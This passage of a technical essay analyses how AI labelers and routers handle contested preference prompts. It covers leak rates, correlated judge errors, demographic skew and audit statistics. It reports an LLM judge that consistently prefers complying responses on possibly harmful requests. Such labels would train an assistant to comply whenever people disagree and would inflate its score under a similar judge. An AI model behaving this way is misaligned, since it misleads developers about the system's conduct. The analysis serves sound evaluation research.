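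leak rate = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose AI labels match a randomly chosen annotator 90% of the time on objective prompts and 60% of the time on the contested prompts the classifier missed. Overall agreement is then (0.9 × 72,000 + 0.6 × 4,000) / 76,000, or 88.4%, only 1.6 points below the 90% it would be with no contested prompts in the pile. The shortfall equals the leak rate multiplied by the difference between the two agreement rates, here 5.3% × 30 points.

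The two agreement rates are invented, but Nakamura and colleagues measured something similar when models and doctoral students sorted political texts under written rules. In the seven studies with more reliable human coding, the models matched a student 89% of the time on texts where the other two students agreed, and 66% where those two disagreed. With those rates, the shortfall would be 1.2 points.

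The base rate has a large effect on the leak rate. The table keeps the router and the two illustrative agreement rates fixed.

| Contested share of all prompts | Missed prompts | Leak rate | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 1.2% | 89.7% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 2.4% | 89.3% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 5.3% | 88.4% |
| 30% | 6,000 | 8.7% | 87.4% |
| 40% | 8,000 | 12.9% | 86.1% |

A low leak rate can therefore come from a good router or from a pool with few contested prompts. In DELPHI's full set of Quora questions, about 5,900 of the 394,702 that GPT-3.5 scored 1, 2 or 3 would count as highly controversial. A router that sent all 394,702 to the AI labeler would have a leak rate of only 1.5%, but it would miss nearly half of the highly controversial questions. The leak rate can also rise without any extra misses. If the router in the example wrongly flagged 30% of objective prompts instead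 of 10%, the AI labeler would receive only 60,000 prompts, and the same 4,000 misses would make up 6.7% of them.

### Why the misses stay hidden

A developer who compares the AI labels with human labels is unlikely to notice the problem. A check of 500 labels has a margin of error of almost three points, which is wider than the 1.6-point shortfall, and the developer doesn't know what the score would have been without the contested prompts.

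Agreement rates also make an AI labeler look better than it is on contested prompts. Suppose people split 60–40 over a pair and the labeler always picks the majority's side. It matches a random annotator 60% of the time, but two random annotators match each other only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The AI labeler therefore scores higher than a person on agreement, even though its labels leave out the preference of the other 40%.

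The labels also look normal. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues gave pairs that annotators had already voted on to an LLM judge, which works like an AI labeler. The judge could name a winner or decline to, and the table shows how often it named one.

| Annotators' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
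| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive when people were divided as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it withheld a verdict slightly more often on diverging pairs, but not on those with strong preferences on both sides, which a developer would most want to find. Yet the judge was able to withhold a verdict, and often did when people considered the two responses equally good.

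Standard reward models don't detect the disagreement either. They separated diverging pairs from agreed ones no better than guessing, and Skywork, a published model with 27 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.494. One model that Zhang and colleagues trained on majority labels gave the winning response an average probability of 79% on agreed MultiPref pairs and 66% on ties. Its predictions on diverging pairs resembled those on agreed pairs.

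An AI labeler's choices on pairs that divide annotators follow patterns, so they can teach the assistant a consistent policy. Zhang and colleagues looked at such pairs in MultiPref where the request was possibly harmful and one response complied while the other refused. The judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both responses refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons, while those that plainly said the assistant couldn't help won 22%.

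The pattern was stronger on the 50 WildBench prompts that the detector rated most divisive. In 42% of them, some responses complied and others refused, and the benchmark's LLM judge preferred compliance every time. Another six prompts were underspecified and had a response that asked for clarification, and that response lost in five of them. The samples are small. Nobody collected votes on these prompts, so most people might also have preferred compliance in many of them. But a labeler that made the same choices would teach the assistant to comply whenever people disagree about whether it should. If the developer then tested the assistant with a similar judge, the assistant's score would go up.

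Developers can miss the problem in human evaluations too if they only look at averages. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the judgments of the two crowdworkers and two experts who rated each MultiPref pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' votes ranked the six models that wrote the responses in the same order, because the reversals largely cancelled out. Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of changing in at least one place. A reward model learns from the individual labels, so a stable ranking is little evidence that those labels are safe to train on.

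### When one model classifies and labels

The pool example assumed that the missed prompts were a random fifth of the contested ones, which is unrealistic if the same model acts as both router and labeler. A model that treats one side's position on a disputed territory as fact will probably misclassify the question as objective, and for the same reason will then wrongly prefer the response that states that position.

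Suppose the model has a one-sided view that it takes for fact on 5,000 of the 20,000 contested prompts. When it acts as the router, it misses 3,250 of those but only 750 of the other 15,000. It still catches 80% overall, and the leak rate is still 5.3%. But the model is one-sided on 81% of the missed prompts, compared with 25% if the misses were random. The 60% agreement rate could be too high, since the model's fixed view might be a minority view.

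Using a different model as the router helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. Models used as graders marked other models' wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistakes themselves, which inflated the scores of weaker models.

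Newer models also share errors when they judge preference pairs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs with trusted labels. Each was right on 91–93% of them, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.64% if their errors were independent. At 7.7 times that rate, they would both be wrong on about 4.9%, so each would share about 60% of its errors with the other.

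Hossain and colleagues convert this overlap into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three frontier models had a ρ of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a ρ of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5.

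Even switching to a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that the two agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models also repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

None of these studies tested a router, and all measured errors against a reference label, which a contested pair lacks. Their results still suggest that a second model would often fail to flag an unstated assumption in the first model's judgment.

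### Agreement among several models as a warning

A developer could have several models label each pair assigned to AI and send the pair to people if the models disagree. The best evidence for this comes from Nakamura and colleagues, whose 13 models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the students. A group of 165 crowdworkers was also more divided on the texts that the models had disagreed about most. Small changes to the instructions changed most models' answers more often on texts that divided the students, so a developer could get some warning from a single model by rewording its instructions.

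Models can also mark a question as uncertain if the labeling form has an option for it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models questions about court opinions and included the option "Unknown/Hard to Say". The less the three human annotators agreed on a question, the more often the models chose that option. This is more encouraging than the results of Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because rating two responses as equally good is different from marking a question as hard to settle. A form for AI labelers could include both a tie option and a "hard to say" option with almost no extra work.

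AI judges can agree with one another without sharing people's standards. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the average correlation between two AI judges on linguistic acceptability, a subjective quality, was 0.356, almost the same as between two people (0.357). But the correlation between an AI judge and a person was only 0.207. If the AI judges had applied the same standards as people, that figure would have been about as high as the other two.

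The gap was wider when judges picked the better of two answers to health questions, the task closest to preference labeling. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, models agreed with each other on 2,430 such pairs with a kappa of 0.445, but agreed with people with a kappa of 0.128. Adding judges didn't close the gap on subjective qualities. For the one quality with checkable requirements, the average of two judges was as close to the human reference as one person was. For linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the researchers estimated that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall slightly short of one person.

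The figures from Nakamura and colleagues are consistent with the same problem. On texts that divided the students, disagreement between the models averaged 0.25, where the maximum is 0.5. The models could have been unanimous on almost half of those texts and still produced that average.

Suppose a developer runs a second check on the 76,000 pairs in the AI pile and sends any pair the models disagree on to people. If the models disagree on half of the 4,000 missed contested prompts and on 10% of the objective ones, people get another 9,200 pairs, and the leak rate (the contested share of the AI pile) falls from 5.3% to 3.0%. At one human label per pair, this costs about $12,000. The models agree on the 2,000 contested prompts that remain, so those are probably the most one-sided.

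Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding small open models to a panel of frontier models, because the two groups made very different errors. Nakamura and colleagues recommend leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, because their disagreement may only reflect poor ability. A mixed panel would probably catch more contested prompts but also send more easy ones to people.

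Some developers keep only the pairs on which several AI judges agree. This removes many mistakes from objective pairs. Among contested pairs, it keeps only those on which the judges share a preference, so the remaining labels are more uniform than the original labels.

### Whose views the AI labels match

If the models lean the same way on missed prompts, it matters whose preferences they lean towards. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compares 23 open models with 971 annotators who rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Its similarity score is 1 if a model spreads its answers over the five-point scale exactly as a group of annotators does, and 0 if all the model's answers are at one end and all the group's are at the other.

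When the models were given no information about the annotators, their answers were all closest to those of college-educated people, and most were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. For models trained to follow instructions, the kind a developer would use as a labeler, the average gap in closeness between White and Black annotators was 0.047. That is equivalent to moving almost a fifth of a model's probability by one step on the scale. The gap between men and women was less than 0.01.

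Asking the model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't solve the problem, and tended to move its answers closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. One comment in the data was a complaint about men who "tell women what they can and can't do with their bodies". Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When Llama 70B answered as a woman, it gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the top half of the scale.

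Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, found a similar racial gap in GPT-4o and Claude. Both models' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. Their offensiveness ratings were also further from those of older people. The researchers stress that these effects are small and that demographics explained little of the difference between the models' ratings and people's.

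Other papers differ on whose views models match most closely. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models judging what is reasonable in legal cases answered more like older, White, male and more educated people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which compared reward models with opinion surveys, found the closest match with people from the American South who had less formal education. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) may explain some of the conflict. It found that the group a model agreed with most depended on the dataset, but different models generally agreed with the same group within a dataset. Disagreement among the annotators predicted whether a model would match a person far better than any demographic trait did.

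Of these studies, only Jha's used pairs of assistant responses. All three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because developers had trained the judges on preferences from similar crowdworkers, but Jha didn't test that.

A developer can't assume that AI labels favour the same group on every subject. For a particular kind of prompt, though, they are likely to favour one group consistently, and switching labelers may not change that.

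### When to send a prompt to people

The router's cutoff should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a prompt is contested, c the cost of human labels for it, and L the loss if a contested prompt goes to the AI labeler. Sending the prompt to people costs c whatever kind of prompt it is. Sending it to the AI labeler costs almost nothing in money, but has an expected loss of p × L. People are the cheaper choice if pL is greater than c, so the rule is:

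send the prompt to people if p > c / L

Five human labels at $1.30 each cost $6.50. If mistakenly sending a contested prompt to an AI labeler costs $65, the developer should use human labelers for every prompt with more than a 10% chance of being contested. The cutoff drops to 1% if the mistake costs $650, and human labels are never worth buying if it costs less than $6.50.

The DELPHI score at which human labels become worth buying depends on L, the cost of sending a contested question to an AI labeler. Given the share of questions at each score that people judged highly controversial, and a price of $6.50 per question, human labels are worth buying for questions with a score of 5 if L is above $54, a score of 4 if L is above $83, and a score of 3 if L is above about $207. A developer who uses a cutoff of 4 is in effect assuming that L is between $83 and $207.

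The rule assumes that p is accurate. Models that predict disagreement can badly underestimate it on the most polarised texts, and a probability based on DELPHI's labels reflects only controversy in the West. The rule also assumes that human labels prevent the whole loss. If they prevent only half of it, for instance because the developer merges the votes, the cutoff doubles to 2c / L.

L, the loss from one miss, is much harder to set than c because it depends on how many similar prompts the router also misses. In the example with 1,000 pairs of explanations, the assistant gave the technical explanation about 2% of the time with no misses, 14% with 100 misses and 60% with 200. The second 100 misses raised the rate almost four times as much as the first 100. A developer who estimates L from the effect of a single label would conclude that misses hardly matter, and could then allow enough of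 them to reverse the assistant's behaviour.

The loss also varies between prompts. Many annotators disagree over length or format, and a mistake there gives some users a longer reply than they wanted. Always answering a grieving person in secular terms, or always complying with a risky request, could do much more harm. The developer could use a separate L for each kind of prompt, but someone has to decide how to weigh a religious user's disappointment against the price of five labels.

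People with different values will also disagree about L. Someone who worries about harmful advice will assign a high L to a labeler that always favours compliance, while someone who finds assistants too cautious may see the same labels as an improvement. A developer can avoid choosing a value for L by setting a budget and sending the prompts with the highest p to human labelers until the money runs out. But this method treats every miss as equally bad, so the developer is still making a judgment about whose disagreements matter.

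## Measuring and correcting the router's misses

A developer can estimate the leak rate by asking people to judge a random sample of the prompts that the router sent to the AI labeler. The raw count needs a correction, because a small panel overlooks many disputes and careless votes create false ones.

### An audit, step by step

1. Draw prompts at random from the AI labeler's pile, whatever score the router gave them.
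2. Ask five annotators to judge each pair without showing them the AI label.
3. Count a pair as divided if the annotators don't all choose the same winner.
4. Divide that count by the sample size to get the apparent leak rate, and compute a 95% interval:

apparent rate ± 1.96 × √(apparent rate × (1 − apparent rate) / sample size)

In the earlier example, 4,000 of the 76,000 prompts in the pile were contested, a leak rate of 5.3%. Auditing 1,000 of them with five annotators each costs $6,500 at $1.30 per label, and about 53 of the 1,000 will be contested. Suppose one person in ten dissents on each contested pair. Five annotators will include a dissenter only 41% of the time, so the audit finds about 22 divided pairs. The apparent rate is 2.2%, with an interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%, which excludes the true rate. Auditing 10,000 prompts would narrow the interval to about 1.9% to 2.4%, but it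 would still be centered on 2.2%.

The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

corrected rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, sensitivity is the share of contested pairs on which the panel disagrees, and specificity is the share of objective pairs on which it is unanimous. With a sensitivity of 0.41 and a specificity of 1, the corrected rate is 0.022 / 0.41, or about 5.4%. The interval becomes 3.2% to 7.6%, which includes the true rate.

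### What the correction assumes

A developer has to estimate the sensitivity, for example by having large panels identify 100 contested pairs and then checking how many of them a panel of five reveals as contested. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which estimates how often a rare event occurs in police reports, shows that the interval must widen when the sensitivity is itself an estimate. With 100 pairs, it grows to about 3.0–8.3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to compute such an interval by redrawing the sample, the sensitivity and the specificity 10,000 times, applying the formula each time, and keeping the middle 95% of the results.

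The formula also assumes that the sensitivity measured on those 100 pairs holds for the prompts the router missed. If the developer takes the pairs from prompts the router caught, the disputes may be more obvious. For example, a panel of five reveals a 30% minority 83% of the time, and dividing 2.2% by 0.83 gives a leak rate of 2.6%, half the true figure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns similarly about error rates from a convenient validation set. The calibration pairs should therefore come from the prompts sent to the AI labeler, although contested pairs are harder to find there.

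Careless votes are a bigger problem. Suppose each annotator accidentally picks the wrong winner 2% of the time. About 10% of objective pairs will then have at least one careless vote, and the audit will find about 115 divided pairs, of which 91 are false alarms. A developer who ignored the careless votes and divided by 0.41 would report a leak rate of 28%. The full formula gives the correct rate, 5.3%, but with an interval from 0% to almost 11%.

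In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each model response, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the responses. They had more than two labels to choose from, which made unanimity harder than in a choice between A and B. Even so, a developer who treats any disagreement as a value conflict will probably include many disagreements that are just noise.

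A second panel can remove most of the false alarms. If 20 new annotators judge each of the 115 divided pairs and the developer keeps only those with at least two dissenters in the new panel, about 22 pairs remain, of which 17 are truly contested. The corrected interval is about 2.3% to 8.2%, and the extra labels cost about $3,000. This method still assumes that slips are random and that the developer knows how common they are, and measuring their rate requires repeating some items.

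The choice of annotators also affects the result. Jha found that crowdworkers and experts sometimes reach opposite verdicts even when each group agrees internally, so a panel drawn from one group can be unanimous on a pair of responses that the other group would judge the opposite way.

Using a model as the auditor would be much cheaper, but it could miss many of the errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked conversations with customer service agents and caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect in them. If such a judge flags defects in 10% of cases, the paper estimates that the true rate is between 29% and 56%. If it flags none, the true rate could be almost anything. Similarly, a model that shares the labeler's assumptions could miss most leaks and give a leak rate near zero.

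### Using the result

If the corrected leak rate is too high, the developer can lower the router's cutoff or send a whole type of prompt to people. Reading the divided pairs helps with this choice. If 15 of the 22 are requests for explanations, the router's instructions probably cause it to classify such requests as objective. The developer can also add the audited prompts to the router's training data, but should then draw a new sample for the next audit.

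Checking whether a change worked requires a larger sample. In the earlier example, sending pairs to people when several models disagreed reduced the leak rate from 5.3% to 3.0%. Two audits of 1,000 prompts each would find about 22 divided pairs before the change and 12 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reliable comparison needs about 3,000 prompts per audit, or almost $20,000 each time.

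### Why borderline prompts are not enough

Auditing only the prompts the router was least sure about can leave most of its misses uncorrected. Suppose the 7,600 prompts closest to the cutoff include 1,140 contested ones, or 15%, and the other 68,400 include 2,860, or 4.2%. An audit of the borderline prompts finds disputes quickly, but even if the developer then sends all 7,600 to people, 2,860 of the 4,000 misses remain.

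Researchers call such confident mistakes "unknown unknowns". *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) describes a classifier trained on photographs of light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs, which confidently classifies light-furred dogs as cats. Checking its least confident predictions would not reveal the mistake. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) reports that confidence scores usually don't help find such errors. Similarly, a router trained on examples in which every contested prompt mentions politics or religion could confidently classify a contested question about gift cards as objective.

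Predictors of disagreement have a related weakness. Zhang and Çöltekin found that theirs underestimated disagreement on the most polarised texts. An AI labeler's confidence is also an unreliable guide. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), an AI judge decided which of two stories was more like a third and reported maximum confidence in most of its verdicts. Among those verdicts, it matched 97.0% of annotators' most confident choices but only 66.7% of their least confident ones.

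A better audit samples both regions and weights each result by the region's share of the pile. The developer could check 500 borderline prompts and 500 others. If borderline prompts make up 10% of the pile and the corrected rates are 15% and 4.2%, the overall leak rate is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 4.2%, or 5.3%. This gives more detail on the borderline region and still estimates the rate for the whole pile.

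### What published pipelines report

No published pipeline from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a leak rate. The closest figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who had people check the automatic tags on 500 random items and found the objectivity tag correct on 87.4%. That leaves 63 errors, but the published total doesn't separate contested pairs tagged as objective from the reverse. About 75% of all their pairs had the objective tag, so a sample of 500 would contain roughly 374 such pairs. The leak rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the errors were misses, to about 17%, if all of them were. Splitting the results by tag would have narrowed this range a great deal.

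*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) had an AI labeler judge every pair, trained a reward model on the labels, and sent people the pairs whose labels the reward model rated least likely to be correct. It repeated this until the labels were about as good as full human annotation, using 6–7% of the human effort. People also checked a sample of the labels rated most likely to be correct, but it was less than 0.1% of the data. In a pile of 76,000 pairs, that is at most 76, of which about three would be contested. Such a sample can reveal that the AI labeler has badly misunderstood the task, but not that it has taken one side on a small share of prompts.

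*A Scalable Pipeline for LLM-Teacher Distillation Labeling* (2026) describes having people score a subset of items, typically a few thousand, chosen to cover different types. The paper's experiments measure only the labeling stage and the computing system behind it, so they don't show what such a check would find.

### Correcting the AI labels statistically

Xia and colleagues correct the labels without identifying which ones are wrong. Their method uses a small set of pairs with both a human and an AI label, and a much larger set with only AI labels. The training loss becomes:

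corrected loss = loss on the large AI-labeled set − (loss on the small set with its AI labels − loss on the small set with its human labels)

The part in brackets estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. Suppose the AI labeler picks the technical explanation 95% of the time in both the large and small sets, and people pick it 40% of the time in the small set. The estimated bias is 55 percentage points, and subtracting it from 95% gives 40%, the human rate. The large set still makes the estimate more precise, but the human labels determine the value it converges to.

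The method needs fewer human labels when the AI labeler agrees with people more often. In the theoretical error bound, the term for human labels depends on √(disagreement rate / number of human labels). Keeping that term the same size therefore takes a quarter as many human labels when the AI labeler disagrees with people on 10% of pairs as when it disagrees on 40%.

In the first three experiments below, Xia and colleagues simulated a biased AI labeler by flipping 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct label on 20% of the pairs. In the fourth, a small model acted as the AI labeler and a larger model stood in for people. The table gives the trained assistant's win rate against the starting model for film reviews and against reference responses for the other tasks.

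| Task | Ordinary training on mixed labels | Corrected training | All labels from the better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as labeler | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

When labels were flipped at random, the correction closed about 90% of the gap for summaries and dialogue, but it closed only 60% when the errors came from a real model. Random flips are easier to correct because they don't favour any kind of response. A second method, which doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model, closed only about a fifth of the gap on summaries when two real models supplied the labels (from 77.6% to 79.0%, where closing the whole gap would have reached 84.3%). Models did the final scoring in all these experiments, and for film reviews a model also supplied the "human"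 labels.

The correction fits poorly with a router that sends only contested prompts to people, because the small human-labeled set has to resemble the large AI-labeled one. Xia and colleagues reweight the human-labeled pairs if a different model wrote their responses, but the weights don't account for a different choice of prompts. If people label only flagged prompts, the correction will estimate the AI labeler's bias on those prompts and apply that estimate to the rest. A random audit of the prompts sent to the AI labeler avoids this problem, so the same labels can be used to estimate how many contested prompts the router missed and to correct for them. But 1,000 audited prompts include only about 53 contested ones, spread over many subjects, which is too few to estimate the bias on any one subject well.

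Even a perfect correction recovers only the average human preference. Suppose 10% of people want a reply that affirms their faith after a loss and 90% want a secular one. An AI labeler that always picks the secular reply is biased by 10 points, and the correction restores the 90–10 split. But with β at 0.1 and a reference model that writes both replies equally often, the odds of the assistant giving the secular reply are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to one, so the religious minority is no better off in practice. The correction also has no effect when the AI labeler swaps the preferences of two opposed groups, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example, because the errors cancel out in the average. The developer could correct for each group separately, but would need enough human labels from each and an assistant that can respond differently to them.

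### Alternatives to a two-way sort

A developer can also change the routing itself. The costs below are for the pool of 100,000 prompts, at $1.30 per human label. They exclude prompts that the router already sends to people, except in rows that cover those prompts.

| Approach | Cost | Main problem left |
|---|---|---|
| Third route: both kinds of label for 10,000 uncertain prompts | $65,000 for five votes each | Misses that the router is confident about |
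| Second check once responses exist, flagging 9,200 pairs | $60,000 for five votes each | Disputes on which the models share a view |
| Automatic checks on 80,000 objective prompts, with people judging the rest | $54,000–$94,000 for one vote each | How to weigh correctness against other qualities |
| Reweighting a judge's attributes | $333 for 256 votes per kind of prompt, plus model calls | Whose priorities to use |

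Adding a third route, which collects both AI and human labels, requires two cutoffs. The router might send prompts with less than a 5% chance of being contested to the AI labeler, those above 30% to people, and everything in between to both. The AI label adds almost nothing to the cost, and comparing it with the human votes shows where the AI labeler disagrees with people, which can help improve the router. Annotators shouldn't see the AI label before they vote. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of public comments, had a person and four models label the same 40 comments independently, and proposes directing further human work to comments the models interpret differently.

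Several recent methods decide which AI labels people should check. *AURA* (2026) estimates the chance that a person would agree with each AI preference label, then uses the estimate to refine the labels when the budget for human review is limited. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses the AI labeler's confidence to choose labels for human review, and its best method often saved nearly as much work as an ideal one could. But it counts any departure from a single reference label as an error, even in its test on classifying the political leaning of news articles. AURA likewise compares each AI label with one human preference and excludes ties. Both methods can find labels that a person would change, but neither records when two people would want different labels.

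A second check can use the two responses, which a prompt-only router doesn't see. The developer can run several models on the pair, as Nakamura and colleagues did with political texts, or apply the divergence score from a reward model, though its accuracy was modest. Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler method, having a model describe how the two responses differ and giving people those pairs first. They didn't try it because they had millions of pairs. Describing the 76,000 pairs in this example would cost less than $760 if each description cost under a cent.

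The check should send pairs with split judgments to people instead of deleting them. In *PADMÉ* (2026), two AI judges filtered pairs that three annotators had also judged, removing 36 and then 10 more. *PADMÉ* concludes that the filter tended to discard pairs on which annotators disagreed, rather than pairs they felt unsure about. Agreement was higher on the remaining pairs, but partly because some disputed pairs were gone. Liu and colleagues also discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't determine a preference.

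Automatic checks work best when one response often passes and the other fails. With a test suite covering all 80,000 objective prompts, one vote on each pair that the tests left undecided would cost about $54,000 if 60% of responses passed and $94,000 if 95% did. Having models mark individual responses as correct or incorrect before annotators read them can lower the price of each vote. Liu and colleagues did this and estimate that each annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. A developer could also collect votes on a sample of the undecided pairs and have the AI labeler judge the others, but that would bring back some of the original misses.

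Reweighting, the method from *JudgeProfile*, needs the fewest human labels. With 256 labels per source, it beat fine-tuning on the same number of labels for all four models tested, although fine-tuning did better for three of the four when it used all the training labels. Judging 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 model calls per pair, which at a cent per call would cost $1.74, more than a human label. Six attributes need only 12 calls and keep much of the benefit. For Qwen3.5-27B, agreement with the reference labels rose from 70.8% to 73.3% with six attributes and to 74.3% with all 87, although *JudgeProfile* used the full training set to choose the six.

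Reusing the weights on a different kind of prompt is risky. Longer responses tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so weights that suit one could make the labels worse in the other. Separate weights for people with different priorities, such as beginners and experienced programmers, would help only if the developer knew which kind of user wrote each prompt.
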